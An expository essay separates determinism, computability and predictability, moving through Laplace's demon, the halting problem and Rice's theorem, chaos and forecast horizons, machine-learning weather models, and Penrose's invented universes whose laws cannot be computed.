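# Determinism, computability and predictability: can the present fix a future that cannot be computed?

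## What do determined, computable and predictable mean?

A system is deterministic if its laws and its complete state at one time allow only one future. A quantity is computable if a mechanical procedure can produce it in finitely many steps, either exactly or, for a real number, to any requested precision. Predictability depends on the forecaster's measurements, limited time and memory, and tolerance for error. People often treat the three as one idea and cite a theorem about one as if it settled a question about another.

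The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the classic statement of determinism in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814; English translation 1902). He imagined an intelligence that knows, at a single instant, every force in nature and the position of everything in it. If it could also analyse these data, one formula would give it the motions of planets and atoms alike, and "the future, as the past, would be present to its eyes". This statement combines three separate claims: that the present state of the universe fixes the later ones, that a calculation leads from the present to the future, and that some being could carry out that calculation.

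Laplace mostly needed the claim that the present fixes the future. He wanted to explain why a lawful world still calls for probabilities, and he argued that a molecule of air follows a course just as certain as a planet's, the only difference being our ignorance. He did not think people could match the intelligence, and said the human mind would stay "infinitely removed" from it. His example of a real forecast, the return of a comet, is much more modest. Edmond Halley recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as a single comet and announced its return for the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn had disturbed the orbit and predicted that the comet would pass closest to the Sun near the start of April 1759. Laplace reports that observation confirmed the date, but the comet came round in mid-March. The forecast was some weeks out, which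 is still very good for an orbit of 76 years.

### Determinism

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, the state at one time "fixes" the future if a description of that state, plus the laws, logically entails the state at every later time. The state has to be complete. For example, the state of the solar system a month ago did not settle that a woman would look up tonight and notice Sirius, because the light she sees was still outside the solar system then.

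If time moves in discrete steps, a deterministic law is a function F that assigns to each state s exactly one successor F(s). If time is continuous, the law is usually a differential equation, and determinism means that each starting state has exactly one solution. Some differential equations have more than one solution from the same starting state. For example, if dx/dt = 2√x and x = 0 at time zero, one solution stays at 0 forever, another is x = t², and others stay at 0 for any length of time before increasing. The equation and starting state therefore do not determine when, if ever, x begins to move.

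It is not settled whether our universe is deterministic. The laws of textbook quantum mechanics involve chance, while the de Broglie–Bohm theory makes the same laboratory predictions from deterministic laws. So most of what follows is about what else would be true if the laws were deterministic.

The definition of determinism doesn't require a method for working out F. F can be any assignment of successors to states, including one that no program can compute. Allori and Bricmont (2025), in *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory*, distinguish determinism from practical predictability, but hold that determinism implies predictability in principle, since given the exact initial state one could determine how the system will evolve. That follows only if F is computable. Landsman (2020), in *Indeterminism and Undecidability*, calls computability "one version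 of" deterministic. That is harmless for the digits of π, which he is discussing, but as a general definition it would rule out any law that is deterministic but not computable.

### Turing machines and computable numbers

To prove that no procedure exists for a task, one first needs an exact definition of a procedure. Alan Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, started from a person calculating on squared paper. He argued that such a person can distinguish only finitely many symbols and be in only finitely many relevant states of mind, so one can break the work into very small moves. The resulting Turing machine has an unlimited tape divided into squares, a head that scans one square at a time, a finite set of internal states, and a finite table of rules. For each internal state and scanned symbol, the table lists what to write, which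 way to move and which state to enter next. Turing's first example uses four states to print 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever. The first state prints 0 and steps right, the second steps right, the third prints 1 and steps right, and the fourth steps right and returns to the first.

The current state and the scanned symbol determine each move of a Turing machine, so the machine is a deterministic system, and a very simple one. Turing also described a universal machine, which reads the coded rule table of any other Turing machine from its tape and imitates that machine. A system is Turing complete if it can imitate every Turing machine in this way, under a computable encoding.

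A function is computable if some Turing machine, started on any input x, eventually halts with f(x) on its tape. The Church–Turing thesis holds that Turing machines can compute everything a person could compute by following rules. It is not a theorem, but most mathematicians accept it, partly because the logician Alonzo Church reached an equivalent definition by a very different route. The definition sets no limit on how long a computation may take. Perales-Eceiza, Cubitt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Undecidability in Physics* that an uncomputable function has no algorithm at all, however slow. The mathematician Émile Borel made the same distinction around 1912, before anyone had a formal notion of algorithm, when he said he was intentionally leaving aside "the practical length of operations" (quoted in Avigad and Brattka, 2012, *Computability and analysis*).

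Physical states usually involve real numbers, and no machine can finish writing infinitely many digits. The modern definition therefore uses approximations. A real number is computable if some machine, given any n, outputs a fraction within 1/2ⁿ of it, as is possible for π and e. Turing originally asked for the digits themselves, and Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, show that this causes trouble even for addition. Suppose a program adds 0.222… to 0.777… digit by digit. As long as the pattern holds, the sum looks like 0.999…, but a later pair of digits might add up to ten or more, which would send a carry all the way to the front, or to less than nine, which would block any such carry. A program that has seen only finitely many digits therefore can't safely write even the first digit of the answer. A program that works with approximations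 can output 1, which is close enough in either case. The two definitions cover the same numbers but differ in what a program can do with a number it receives as input.

A machine that works from approximations to a real number can compute only continuous functions of that number. The rule "go left if x is below zero, otherwise go right" is deterministic but not continuous. If x is exactly zero, no approximation, however fine, rules out a value slightly below zero, so the machine never reaches an answer. The failure is mild, because the procedure works for every other value of x, but it shows that a law can fix the next step without giving a method that always finds it.

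### The halting problem

The halting problem is to tell, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever stop. No algorithm solves it, and the proof takes a few lines.

Suppose a program H could always correctly determine whether a program p halts on an input x. We could then build another program, q, which takes the text of a program p as its input and runs H to check whether p halts when given its own text. If H outputs yes, q loops forever. If H outputs no, q halts. Now suppose we run q on its own text. If q halts, H must have output no, which is wrong. If q runs forever, H must have output yes, which is also wrong. So no such H can exist.

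Turing usually gets the credit for this result. Hamkins and Nenu accept this only with a qualification, because Turing's paper never uses the word "halt" and his machines are meant to run forever, printing digits. He did prove that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine ever prints a given symbol, which is very nearly the same problem. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958.

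If a program halts, running it for long enough will show that. Checking whether its complete configuration recurs will also reveal a program stuck in an exact loop. The hard cases are programs that run forever without repeating a configuration, which requires unlimited memory.

### Rice's theorem

H. G. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended the result to properties of a program's input–output behaviour, which don't depend on how the code looks or how long it runs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it has the property.

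Such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. Suppose that a program that never halts on any input lacks the property, and that some program g has it. (If the non-halting program has the property, the same argument works for the property's negation.) Given a program p and an input x, we can write a new program that first runs p on x and then, if that run finishes, behaves like g. If p halts on x, the new program computes what g computes, so it has the property. If p does not halt on x, the new program never halts, so it lacks the property. Testing the new program for the property would therefore determine whether p halts on x.

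People regularly overstate Rice's theorem. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues say it means that, for an arbitrary program, the only way to know what it does is to run it, but they immediately add that such questions are decidable for many programs. Rice himself wrote that there is no "effective general method" but added in the same paragraph that "there will exist special methods for particular functions". The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving a property of a given program, or from writing a program so that the proof is easy.

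Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, consider verifiers that answer either "true" or "don't know", and call a verifier sound if it never answers "true" wrongly. Sound verifiers exist and are useful, but for any non-trivial input–output property, Rice's theorem rules out a sound verifier that also confirms every true case. The theorem does not cover some properties, such as "stops within n steps on every input", which depends on running time and can differ between two programs that compute the same function.

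### Families of questions, and the word "ever"

Only an infinite family of questions can be undecidable. Suppose a program searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and halts if it finds one. Of two trivial programs, one printing "yes" and the other "no", one correctly answers whether the search halts. The answer is therefore computable, even if nobody knows which program is right. The same is true of any finite list of questions, because some program prints the correct table of answers. An undecidable problem must therefore, as Perales-Eceiza and colleagues put it, conceal an infinity somewhere, whether in the number of cases, the number of particles or the precision.

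A sequence can be uncomputable even if each of its terms is computable. For example, if all programs are numbered, we can define h(n) as 1 if the nth program halts when started on a blank tape and 0 if it does not. Each h(n) is computable because it is either 0 or 1. *Singular Linear Differential-Algebraic Equations with Constant Coefficients Necessarily Admit Non-Computable Solutions* (2026) uses the standard definition of a computable sequence, which requires a single machine that produces every term. The sequence h is not computable because no such machine exists for it.

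Logicians also use "undecidable" for a single statement that a given set of axioms can neither prove nor refute, though "independent" is a better word for that. The two senses are connected. If a set of axioms correctly settled every case of a problem, one could decide the problem by listing proofs until one settled the case in question. So every undecidable problem has cases that a given set of axioms leaves open. For example, in 2016 Scott Aaronson and Adam Yedidia built an explicit Turing machine with 7,910 states that the standard axioms of set theory cannot prove to run forever, though stronger axioms can settle the case.

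Whether a system ever does something can be undecidable even when each of its steps is computable. Suppose the step rule F is computable. Then a single program can take any exactly described starting state and any number n, apply F n times, and return the resulting state. The program always finishes, however complicated the system's behaviour. Reachability is the question of whether the system ever enters a given region of states. If it does, running the system will eventually confirm this, but if it never does, the run just continues, and no finite part of the run need show that the system will stay out of the region. The halting problem is reachability with "has stopped" as the region. Whether something happens infinitely often is harder still to decide, in the sense that even a device that solved the halting problem could not answer it in every case.

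When someone claims that a deterministic system with a computable rule and exactly described states is undecidable, it helps to check whether the question contains an unbounded word such as "ever". Replacing "ever" with a deadline makes the question decidable, though answering it may still take a lot of computation.

### Predictability and cost

That cost is what separates a computable future from a predictable one. A calculation that finishes after the event is no use as a forecast, even if its result is correct. Complexity theory sorts decidable problems by how the resources they need grow with the length of the input:

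- P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the length of the input.
- NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a machine can check in polynomial time.
- PSPACE is the class of problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

P lies inside NP, and NP inside PSPACE. Whether P and NP differ is still an open problem.

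Even with perfect knowledge of the laws and enough computing power, a forecaster may fail for lack of precise data. In weather or billiards, small errors in the starting state can grow exponentially. This does not count against determinism, because the equations of a chaotic system are as deterministic as those of a clock. Even experts have confused predictability with determinism. Allori and Bricmont cite a lecture by the mathematician Sir James Lighthill, on the three hundredth anniversary of Newton's *Principia*, in which he began by discussing false generalisations about predictability and ended up describing them as false claims about determinism.

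Predictability does not require determinism either. Even if radioactive decay is pure chance, physicists can forecast very accurately what fraction of a large sample will remain in a year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that, for finite forecasters like us, the two notions are not logically connected.

The halting problem also gives an example of a system that is deterministic but not computable. A hypothetical device has a counter and a lamp. The counter goes up by one at each tick, and when it shows n, the lamp is on if h(n) is 1 and off if h(n) is 0. Every state has exactly one successor, so the device is deterministic, but no program can compute the lamp's state for every n. Nobody knows how to build such a device. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose has invented imaginary universes with laws of this kind.

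| Combination | Example | What one can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Determined and easily forecast | The return of Halley's comet | The date, decades ahead, to within weeks even with eighteenth-century methods |
| Determined and computable, but practically unpredictable | A tossed coin, a long run of billiard collisions | The outcome from an exact starting state, which nobody can measure |
| Determined, with an undecidable long run | A universal Turing machine started on an arbitrary tape | The state after any given number of steps, but not, for every tape, whether the machine ever halts |
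| Determined by a non-computable law | The counter and lamp | Some individual states, but no program gives them all |

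## How far ahead can a deterministic system be forecast from imperfect measurements?

Nobody can measure the starting state of a physical system exactly, so how far ahead it can be forecast depends on how fast small errors grow. An error in the position of Halley's comet grows slowly, so astronomers could forecast its return decades ahead. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially and the forecast soon becomes worthless. According to Physics Today's *Chaos at fifty*, physicists before the nineteenth century tacitly assumed that approximate knowledge of the present gives approximate knowledge of the future. This assumption had worked well for planets and comets.

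### The doubling map

The simplest chaotic system is probably the doubling map. Its state is a number x between 0 and 1, and each step doubles x and drops the whole-number part. If x starts at 0.3, for example, the next states are 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and so on. It helps to treat 0 and 1 as the same point, like 0 and 12 on a clock face.

In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole-number part deletes the digit that has just crossed the point. So 0.10110… becomes 0.0110…, and then 0.110… after the next step. A program that can read any number of digits of x can compute the state after n steps to k digits by reading the first n + k digits and ignoring the first n.

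A forecaster who measures x with an error of 2⁻⁵⁰ knows about 50 of its binary digits, which is like knowing a position on the Earth's equator to within 36 nanometres. Each step uses up one digit, so about ten are left after 40 steps, and after 50 the forecaster knows nothing about where x is. Quanta Magazine's *'Next-Level' Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* describes the same loss in decimal digits, with uncertainty spreading leftwards. It then turns to an idealised machine by Cris Moore whose long-run behaviour no algorithm can always work out, even from an exact start.

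### The forecast horizon

The Lyapunov exponent λ measures how fast small errors grow. If two trajectories start a tiny distance δ apart, then after time t the distance between them is roughly δe^(λt), as long as it remains small. More exactly, λ is the long-run average of (1/t) ln(distance at time t / starting distance), for a starting distance that is vanishingly small. Suppose a forecast stops being useful when its error reaches Δ. Setting δe^(λt) equal to Δ gives the horizon:

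t ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

For the doubling map, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step, and the formula gives the same 50 steps as before. Because the horizon grows only with the logarithm of the measurement's precision, a thousandfold better measurement adds ln(1000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, however long the horizon already was. In the doubling map, that is about ten more steps. If errors grew in proportion to time instead, the same improvement would make the horizon a thousand times longer.

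In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, but the states stay within bounds. The system stretches small differences and then folds them back into the same limited space. In the doubling map, the folding step is dropping the whole-number part. Exponential growth of errors isn't enough for chaos on its own. The difference between two bank accounts at the same interest rate also grows exponentially, but the percentage difference stays the same and the balances are easy to forecast.

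The growth rate can also change during a run. *Classical and Quantum Chaos from Foundations to Holography* (Shukla, 2026) describes three gravitating bodies with masses 3, 4 and 5, released from rest at the corners of a right-angled triangle. While the bodies keep passing close to one another, the measured exponent stays near 0.3 per unit of time, so a thousandfold better measurement would extend the forecast by about 23 units. Eventually the lightest body escapes and the other two settle into orbit around each other. After that, errors no longer grow exponentially, and forecasting becomes much easier. Small differences can also grow quickly in less obviously physical processes, such as training neural networks.

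### What happens on a computer

An ordinary simulation of the doubling map is a poor check on these results, because every trajectory it computes ends at 0. Double-precision numbers, the usual format for scientific work, have 53 significant binary digits. The computer doubles them and drops the whole-number part exactly, so no step introduces a rounding error. But each step removes a digit from the front and adds a zero at the back, so any stored number between ½ and 1 reaches 0 within 53 steps. The computer stores 0.1 as 3602879701896397/2⁵⁵, which reaches exactly 0 after 55 steps and stays there. The true trajectory from 0.1 never reaches 0, because it repeats the cycle 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 forever.

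The meteorologist Edward Lorenz pointed out in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963) that a computer with a fixed number of bits per number has only finitely many states, so any bounded simulation must eventually repeat itself. He thought this could be ignored if the possible states far outnumber the steps. That is usually true, but not for the doubling map. The computer has more than 10¹⁵ numbers available between 0 and 1, yet the simulation reaches zero after about 55 steps and stays there. Lorenz also mentioned that increasing the precision during the run would avoid the problem, which works here if some rule supplies the further digits of the starting number.

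Most chaotic simulations don't collapse like this, because their arithmetic involves rounding, which keeps adding new digits at the end of the numbers. These digits are wrong, and the errors grow like any others. After a while, the computed trajectory is far from the true trajectory with the same starting point.

Dmitri Anosov and Rufus Bowen proved shadowing theorems for systems that stretch or shrink differences at a steady enough rate everywhere. In these systems, a computed trajectory with a small error at each step stays close to some true trajectory, which starts from a slightly different state. A short proof for the doubling map starts at the last computed point and works backwards, at each stage choosing whichever of the two possible predecessors is nearer to the computed one. Going backwards halves every difference, so if the computer made an error of at most ε at each step, the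 two trajectories are never more than ε/2 + ε/4 + ε/8 + … apart, which is at most ε.

So the simulation shows something the system could do, but not necessarily what it will do, because the true trajectory nearby starts from a different state than the system does. The behaviour may also be atypical. The collapsing simulation is the exact trajectory of the number in the computer's memory, so it passes the shadowing test, but almost no real number has a trajectory that collapses. Many systems of practical interest also stretch too unevenly for the theorem to apply, and their simulations may stay close to a true trajectory only for a limited time.

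### Lorenz's two results

In 1963 Lorenz mainly studied deterministic systems that never repeat themselves, and then considered what his results meant for very long-range weather forecasting. He proved a result about systems whose states stay within bounds and whose laws give each state one future that varies continuously with it. Such a system must eventually come very close to a state it has been near before. If its trajectory were stable, these two nearly identical states would have nearly identical futures, and the system would go on approximately repeating its past forever. So a trajectory that keeps returning near its old states without settling into a repeating pattern must be unstable. The proof does not rule out a trajectory that starts out stable and gradually becomes less so. Lorenz thought this implausible for the atmosphere, since it would mean that long-range forecasting gets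 harder as time passes.

He then gave an example, simplified from equations for a fluid heated from below:

dx/dt = σ(y − x), dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − βz

Here x describes how strongly the fluid turns over, and y and z describe temperature differences. With σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3, almost every solution is nonperiodic and all are unstable. The largest Lyapunov exponent is about 0.9, so measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by less than eight units of time. Still, a precise enough measurement would in principle allow a forecast to any horizon.

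In 1969 Lorenz argued that the atmosphere may not allow even this. Air moves in eddies of many sizes, and errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large ones. Suppose an error takes time T to spread from eddies of half the largest size to the largest, and each earlier doubling in size takes a fixed fraction r of the time that the next one takes. An error that begins in arbitrarily small eddies still reaches the largest after

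T(1 + r + r² + …) = T/(1 − r)

which is finite if r is less than 1. Measuring ever smaller eddies therefore buys less and less time, and the total never exceeds this limit. With Lorenz's numbers the limit was about an hour for cumulus clouds, a few days for weather systems the size of a cyclone, and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

The forecast limit depends on r, which depends on how the flow's energy is spread over eddies of different sizes. If the energy at wavenumber k (the number of waves that fit in a given distance) falls off as k^(−5/3), a standard estimate gives r ≈ 0.63 and a limit of about 2.7T. If it falls off as k⁻³, small eddies turn over no faster than large ones, so r is 1 and the sum grows without limit. The main objection to the 1969 model, given in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, is that it combined an equation for two-dimensional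 flow with a −5/3 spectrum. *On the predictability of flows with many scales* (Snyder, 2004) reports that turbulence models suggest an intrinsic limit in three dimensions but not in two. Aircraft measurements of the atmosphere show an exponent near −3 at large scales and near −5/3 below a few hundred kilometres, so Lorenz's argument probably applies at the smaller scales.

The limit is absolute only if eddies can be arbitrarily small. In real air, viscosity smooths out motion at scales of millimetres, and below that the logarithmic formula applies again. This does not help forecasters, because they will never measure the whole atmosphere to the millimetre. If there were no smallest eddy, as in the idealised case, the future state would not vary continuously with the present one, so no machine working from approximations could compute it, even if the laws allowed only one future.

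### How far ahead can we forecast the weather?

Physics-based simulations broadly support Lorenz's estimate. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, describe three stages of error growth. Tiny errors first grow in storm clouds and completely scramble the cloud pattern within 6 to 12 hours. They then spread outwards, partly through gravity waves, and reach planetary scales after about two weeks. "Butterfly effect" here means this fast growth from small scales to large, rather than sensitivity to initial conditions in general.

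Large-scale errors in the starting state currently limit real weather forecasts more than the butterfly effect does, so better measurements are still worth having. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that the butterfly effect becomes the main limit only when errors in the starting state fall to about 10% of their present size. Durran and Gingrich (2014) suggest that large-scale errors may often limit forecasts of medium-sized weather systems too.

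The best current forecasts increasingly come from neural networks, which developers train on about 40 years of reconstructed past weather to predict the next 6 to 24 hours. Feeding each output back in as the next input gives a longer forecast. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that such forecasts stayed useful for 9.1 days with a network they trained themselves and 9.3 days with Huawei's Pangu-Weather. They counted a forecast as useful while its predicted departures from normal, in a standard map of the mid-atmosphere, had a correlation of at least 0.6 with the real ones. Both results are several days short of the supposed limit.

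In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) argue that the limit itself is wrong. They used the known later weather to find better starting states for GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather network. In each round, they calculated how a small change in the starting state would affect the forecast error and adjusted the state to reduce that error, gradually extending the period they were fitting. Across 732 starting times in 2020, the average error at ten days fell by 86%, with no failures. In a subset fitted over 32 days, forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and showed statistically detectable skill until day 33.

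Nobody can use this method for a real forecast, because it requires knowing the weather one is trying to predict. The paper presents it as proof that good starting states exist. But the existence of a good starting state doesn't by itself show that a system is predictable. In the doubling map, any sequence of left and right halves, even one chosen by tossing coins, has a starting number that reproduces it exactly, and this doesn't make coin tosses predictable. GraphCast is far more constrained, since the adjustable starting values amount to only about 1.6% of the values in the 32-day trajectory, so the long fit does need explaining. One possible explanation is that the adjustments compensate for GraphCast's own mistakes.

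When Vonich and Hakim gave Pangu-Weather the starting states they had improved using GraphCast, its error at day four fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. They then left the starting state alone and adjusted the network instead. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) found that a small correction to GraphCast's weights, fitted separately to each forecast, reduced the ten-day error by 76%, compared with 79% for adjusting the starting state and 80% for both together. Since either change removes most of the error, a good fit can't show whether the error came from the starting state or the model. They also cite an earlier result that errors in a model limit how closely any of its trajectories can follow the real one. They now say that the new experiments make their 30-day result less certain as evidence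 for a longer limit on forecasting.

These networks may also leave out the process thought to limit predictability. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, found that tiny differences grew only slowly in Pangu-Weather, as if the atmosphere had no limit of predictability. In their 2026 study, they tested six models with starting differences a thousandth the size of present-day uncertainty. Some showed no fast growth. In the others, the fast growth came from numerical noise and in some cases depended on the type of processor used. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, looked at four newer models that generate a range of possible forecasts. Errors moved to larger scales over time, but the models were poor at reproducing the rapid early growth at small scales.

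Hassanzadeh and colleagues think that leaving small, fast motions out of the training data causes both the good forecasts and the missing butterfly effect. They tested this on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, training 12 networks of the same design on more or less complete data. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. Their largest Lyapunov exponent was about an eighth of the true one. Networks trained on the complete data reproduced the fast error growth, and their forecasts were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather follows the same pattern. Its 24-hour-step version gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and its one-hour-step version for only 2.0 days. The toy atmosphere is better evidence, though, because the one-hour version of Pangu-Weather also takes 24 times as many steps, each of which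 can add error.

If they are right, a network can learn the average effect of small motions on large ones without simulating the small motions, and so avoid the errors they bring. The network would then forecast better, but its skill would be a poor measure of how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted. For now I trust the physics-based simulations more, which give a limit of roughly two to three weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days* itself lists limits from such simulations of about 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

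### Why averages are easier

Forecasters can confidently say that next July in Paris will be warmer than next January, but not whether it will rain on the 14th. The doubling map shows how averages can be predictable when individual values are not. After 50 steps a forecaster can't tell where x is, but for almost every starting number, in the long run x spends half its time below ½ and averages ½.

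The stretching that ruins the forecast of a single trajectory helps here. Suppose a smooth probability curve describes the forecaster's uncertainty about x. Each step stretches the curve to twice its width, cuts it in two and averages the halves, which at least halves its steepest slope. After ten steps the steepest slope is less than a thousandth of what it was, and the curve is almost flat whatever its original shape, so errors in measuring the starting state no longer matter.

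Lorenz made a similar point about turbulence, whose statistics are often regular even though its details are not. Weather forecasters have to predict the details, while climate scientists want the statistics, which depend mainly on lasting conditions such as sunlight and the composition of the air. An intermediate approach is to run many simulations from slightly different starting states and report how often each outcome occurs. Lorenz (1975) explained that forecasters can't do better because, if they can't identify the true starting state from their observations, they have no basis for saying which of the later states will follow.

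Good statistics still require a good model. Computed in double precision, the doubling map gets even the long-run average wrong, giving 0 instead of ½. Hassanzadeh and colleagues raise a related concern about neural networks that model climate, because the small motions missing from the training data may matter more over decades than over a week.

### Does chaos limit a very capable predictor?

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) argues that chaos limits how skilled any intelligence can be. His example is a ball bouncing without friction between three disks, each with a radius of R = 2 cm and separated by gaps of L = 5 cm.

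If the ball's path is off by a small distance d as it approaches a disk, the ball hits the curved surface at a point where the surface's angle differs by at least d/R. Reflection doubles this difference, so the ball's new direction is off by at least 2d/R. After crossing the gap to the next disk, the ball is off by at least 2Ld/R, or 5d. The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, grows by a factor of at least 5¹² in 12 bounces, to at least 2.4 cm, and the ball may miss the next disk.

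Better equipment can't help much, because under quantum mechanics, measuring the ball's position much more precisely than this makes its velocity less certain. That uncertainty spoils the forecast after a similar number of bounces. Heninger concludes that a superintelligence might forecast the first eight bounces or so better than we can, but would reach the same limit soon afterwards.

The calculation is correct for a ball that nobody touches, but it doesn't show a limit on how well people can play pinball. Heninger himself says that professionals catch the ball on a flipper, send it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, and keep it away from the chaotic parts of the table. So they don't need to know what the ball would do after 12 bounces between the disks.

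A player with fast enough equipment could keep the ball among the disks. Suppose a camera measures the ball's path to a tenth of a millimetre after each bounce and a small magnet corrects it. The error may grow to half a millimetre or more before the next correction, but it never grows for 12 bounces in a row. In the doubling map, forecasting a thousand steps takes a thousand digits at the start, but steering that far takes only a few new digits at each step. The pushes can also be very small, because the system is so sensitive. Engineers use this kind of fast feedback to hold unstable plasma in place in fusion experiments.

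So the argument is strongest where the predictor can only watch, or can act only too late or too weakly to keep up with the growing errors, as is still the case in weather forecasting. Elsewhere, how well an agent can do depends on two things that a limit on passive forecasting doesn't determine: how quickly it can measure and respond, and whether it can reach its goal by a route that avoids the chaos.

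## Can a law fix every next state and still be impossible to compute?

Better data would always improve predictions of a chaotic system, at least in principle. Under some other laws, even the exact state and unlimited computing time are not enough to predict the future. Penrose invented two small universes with such laws, one in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and one in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Both move in discrete steps, every state has exactly one successor, and anyone could write a state down exactly, so measurement error plays no part. In a summary of the first book, Penrose (1990) distinguishes this problem from chaos, describing chaotic systems as non-computable "in practice, rather than in principle".

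### A universe built on the halting problem

The state of the first universe is a pair of whole numbers (m, n). Its law refers to a fixed universal Turing machine, U. Since U is universal, the single number m can code both a program and its input, so no algorithm can tell, for every m, whether U halts when started on m. The law has two cases:

- If U halts on m, the next state is (m + 1, n).
- If U never halts on m, the next state is (n + 1, m).

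Suppose that U halts on 0, 1, 2 and 4 but not on 3 or 5. Starting from (0, 0), the universe goes through (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0), (1, 3), (2, 3), (3, 3), (4, 3), (5, 3), (4, 5), (5, 5) and (6, 5).

In *computability in classical physics*, a question on the website Physics Forums, klen, a reader of the book, asks why the next state should be (m + 1, n) if U halts. Penrose simply chose that rule, and there is no deeper reason for it. The question also makes the easy mistake of treating U as a machine that works out the universe's next state. The law depends on whether U halts, but U does not run this universe.

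Now suppose some program could compute the next state from every state. To find out whether U halts on m, we could give the program the state (m, m + 1). If U halts on m, the next state is (m + 1, m + 1), and if it doesn't, the next state is (m + 2, m). The first number therefore tells us whether U halts. Such a program would solve the halting problem, so it can't exist. (We can't use the state (m, m) for this test, because both cases lead from there to (m + 1, m).)

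Even the single history that starts at (0, 0) can't be computed. Its first number eventually reaches every m. When it first reaches any m above zero, the second number is smaller than m, so the two cases lead to different states and the next state shows whether U halts on m. A program that printed this history would therefore also solve the halting problem.

A forecaster in this universe could still make guesses that improve, for example by running U on each m for N steps and assuming that it never halts if it hasn't stopped by then. If N is large enough, the first thousand predicted states will all be right, and they will stay right for every larger N. But no program can calculate how large N has to be for every number of states, whereas a program computing π can calculate a limit on its error. A law that depended on whether a program halts on *every* input would be even harder to predict,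 because no method of making and revising guesses would eventually settle on the right answer in every case.

### A universe of tiles

The second universe uses polyominoes, which are shapes made of equal squares joined edge to edge, like dominoes or the pieces in Tetris. A set of polyominoes tiles the plane if copies of its shapes can cover an infinite flat surface without gaps or overlaps. A program can list all the finite sets in order as S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on. The state of the universe is a pair of these sets, (S_q, S_r), and the law is again a choice between two cases:

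- If S_q tiles the plane, the next state is (S_{q+1}, S_r).
- If it doesn't, the next state is (S_r, S_{q+1}).

If the list begins with the empty set, the single square and the domino, the first few states are (S₀, S₀), (S₀, S₁), (S₁, S₁), (S₂, S₁) and (S₃, S₁). The empty set covers nothing, so the first two steps follow the second case. The square and the domino both tile the plane, so the next two steps follow the first case.

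We can test whether S_q tiles the plane by starting the universe at (S_q, S_q) and checking whether S_{q+1} appears in first or second place. A program that computed every transition would therefore solve the tiling problem, but Robert Berger proved in 1966 that no algorithm can.

Berger worked with square tiles that have coloured edges. Touching edges must match in colour, and each tile must keep its orientation. His main idea was to make a tiling record the run of a Turing machine. Each row of tiles represents the machine's tape at one moment, and the row above it represents the tape one step later. The colours carry the symbols and the machine's internal state upwards, so the rows fit together only if they follow the machine's rules. If there is no tile for the halted state, a machine that runs forever gives an endless stack of rows, while a machine that halts leaves a row that no other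 row can fit on top of.

The hard part is ensuring that the machine starts, since otherwise tiles representing blank tape could cover the plane. Berger added tiles that force a pattern that never repeats exactly and contains larger and larger areas where a run has to begin. Solomon Golomb later extended the result to polyominoes, essentially by replacing the colours with bumps and notches.

Berger needed a pattern that never repeats. Joyce, interviewing Penrose for *Plus* magazine, explains that the tiling problem would be solvable if every set that tiles the plane could do so in a repeating pattern. One could search for a repeating block and, at the same time, for a square area too large for the shapes to cover. One of the searches would always succeed, because shapes that can cover square areas of every size can also cover the whole plane. Since the tiling problem is not solvable, some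 sets must tile the plane only in non-repeating ways. The first one found had 20,426 tiles. Penrose later reduced this to two shapes, and Wolfram Science's *Polyominoes* credits him with a set of polyominoes, announced in 1994, that also forces non-repeating patterns.

Penrose told Joyce that people ask him after talks how he can know that his own shapes tile the plane if the problem is non-computable. Berger's theorem doesn't rule out a proof for particular shapes, and Penrose has one for his. Many individual steps of the tile universe may also be easy to work out.

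### What the invented universes prove

Like the counter and lamp described earlier, both universes show that determinism does not entail computability. Neither is evidence that any real law is non-computable, because they have no space, matter or energy, and Penrose deliberately made them non-computable. In 1990 he guessed that Newtonian mechanics is computable, given reasonable forces and computable starting data. He expected non-computable physics, if there is any, to come from an undiscovered theory covering the gap between quantum and classical physics.

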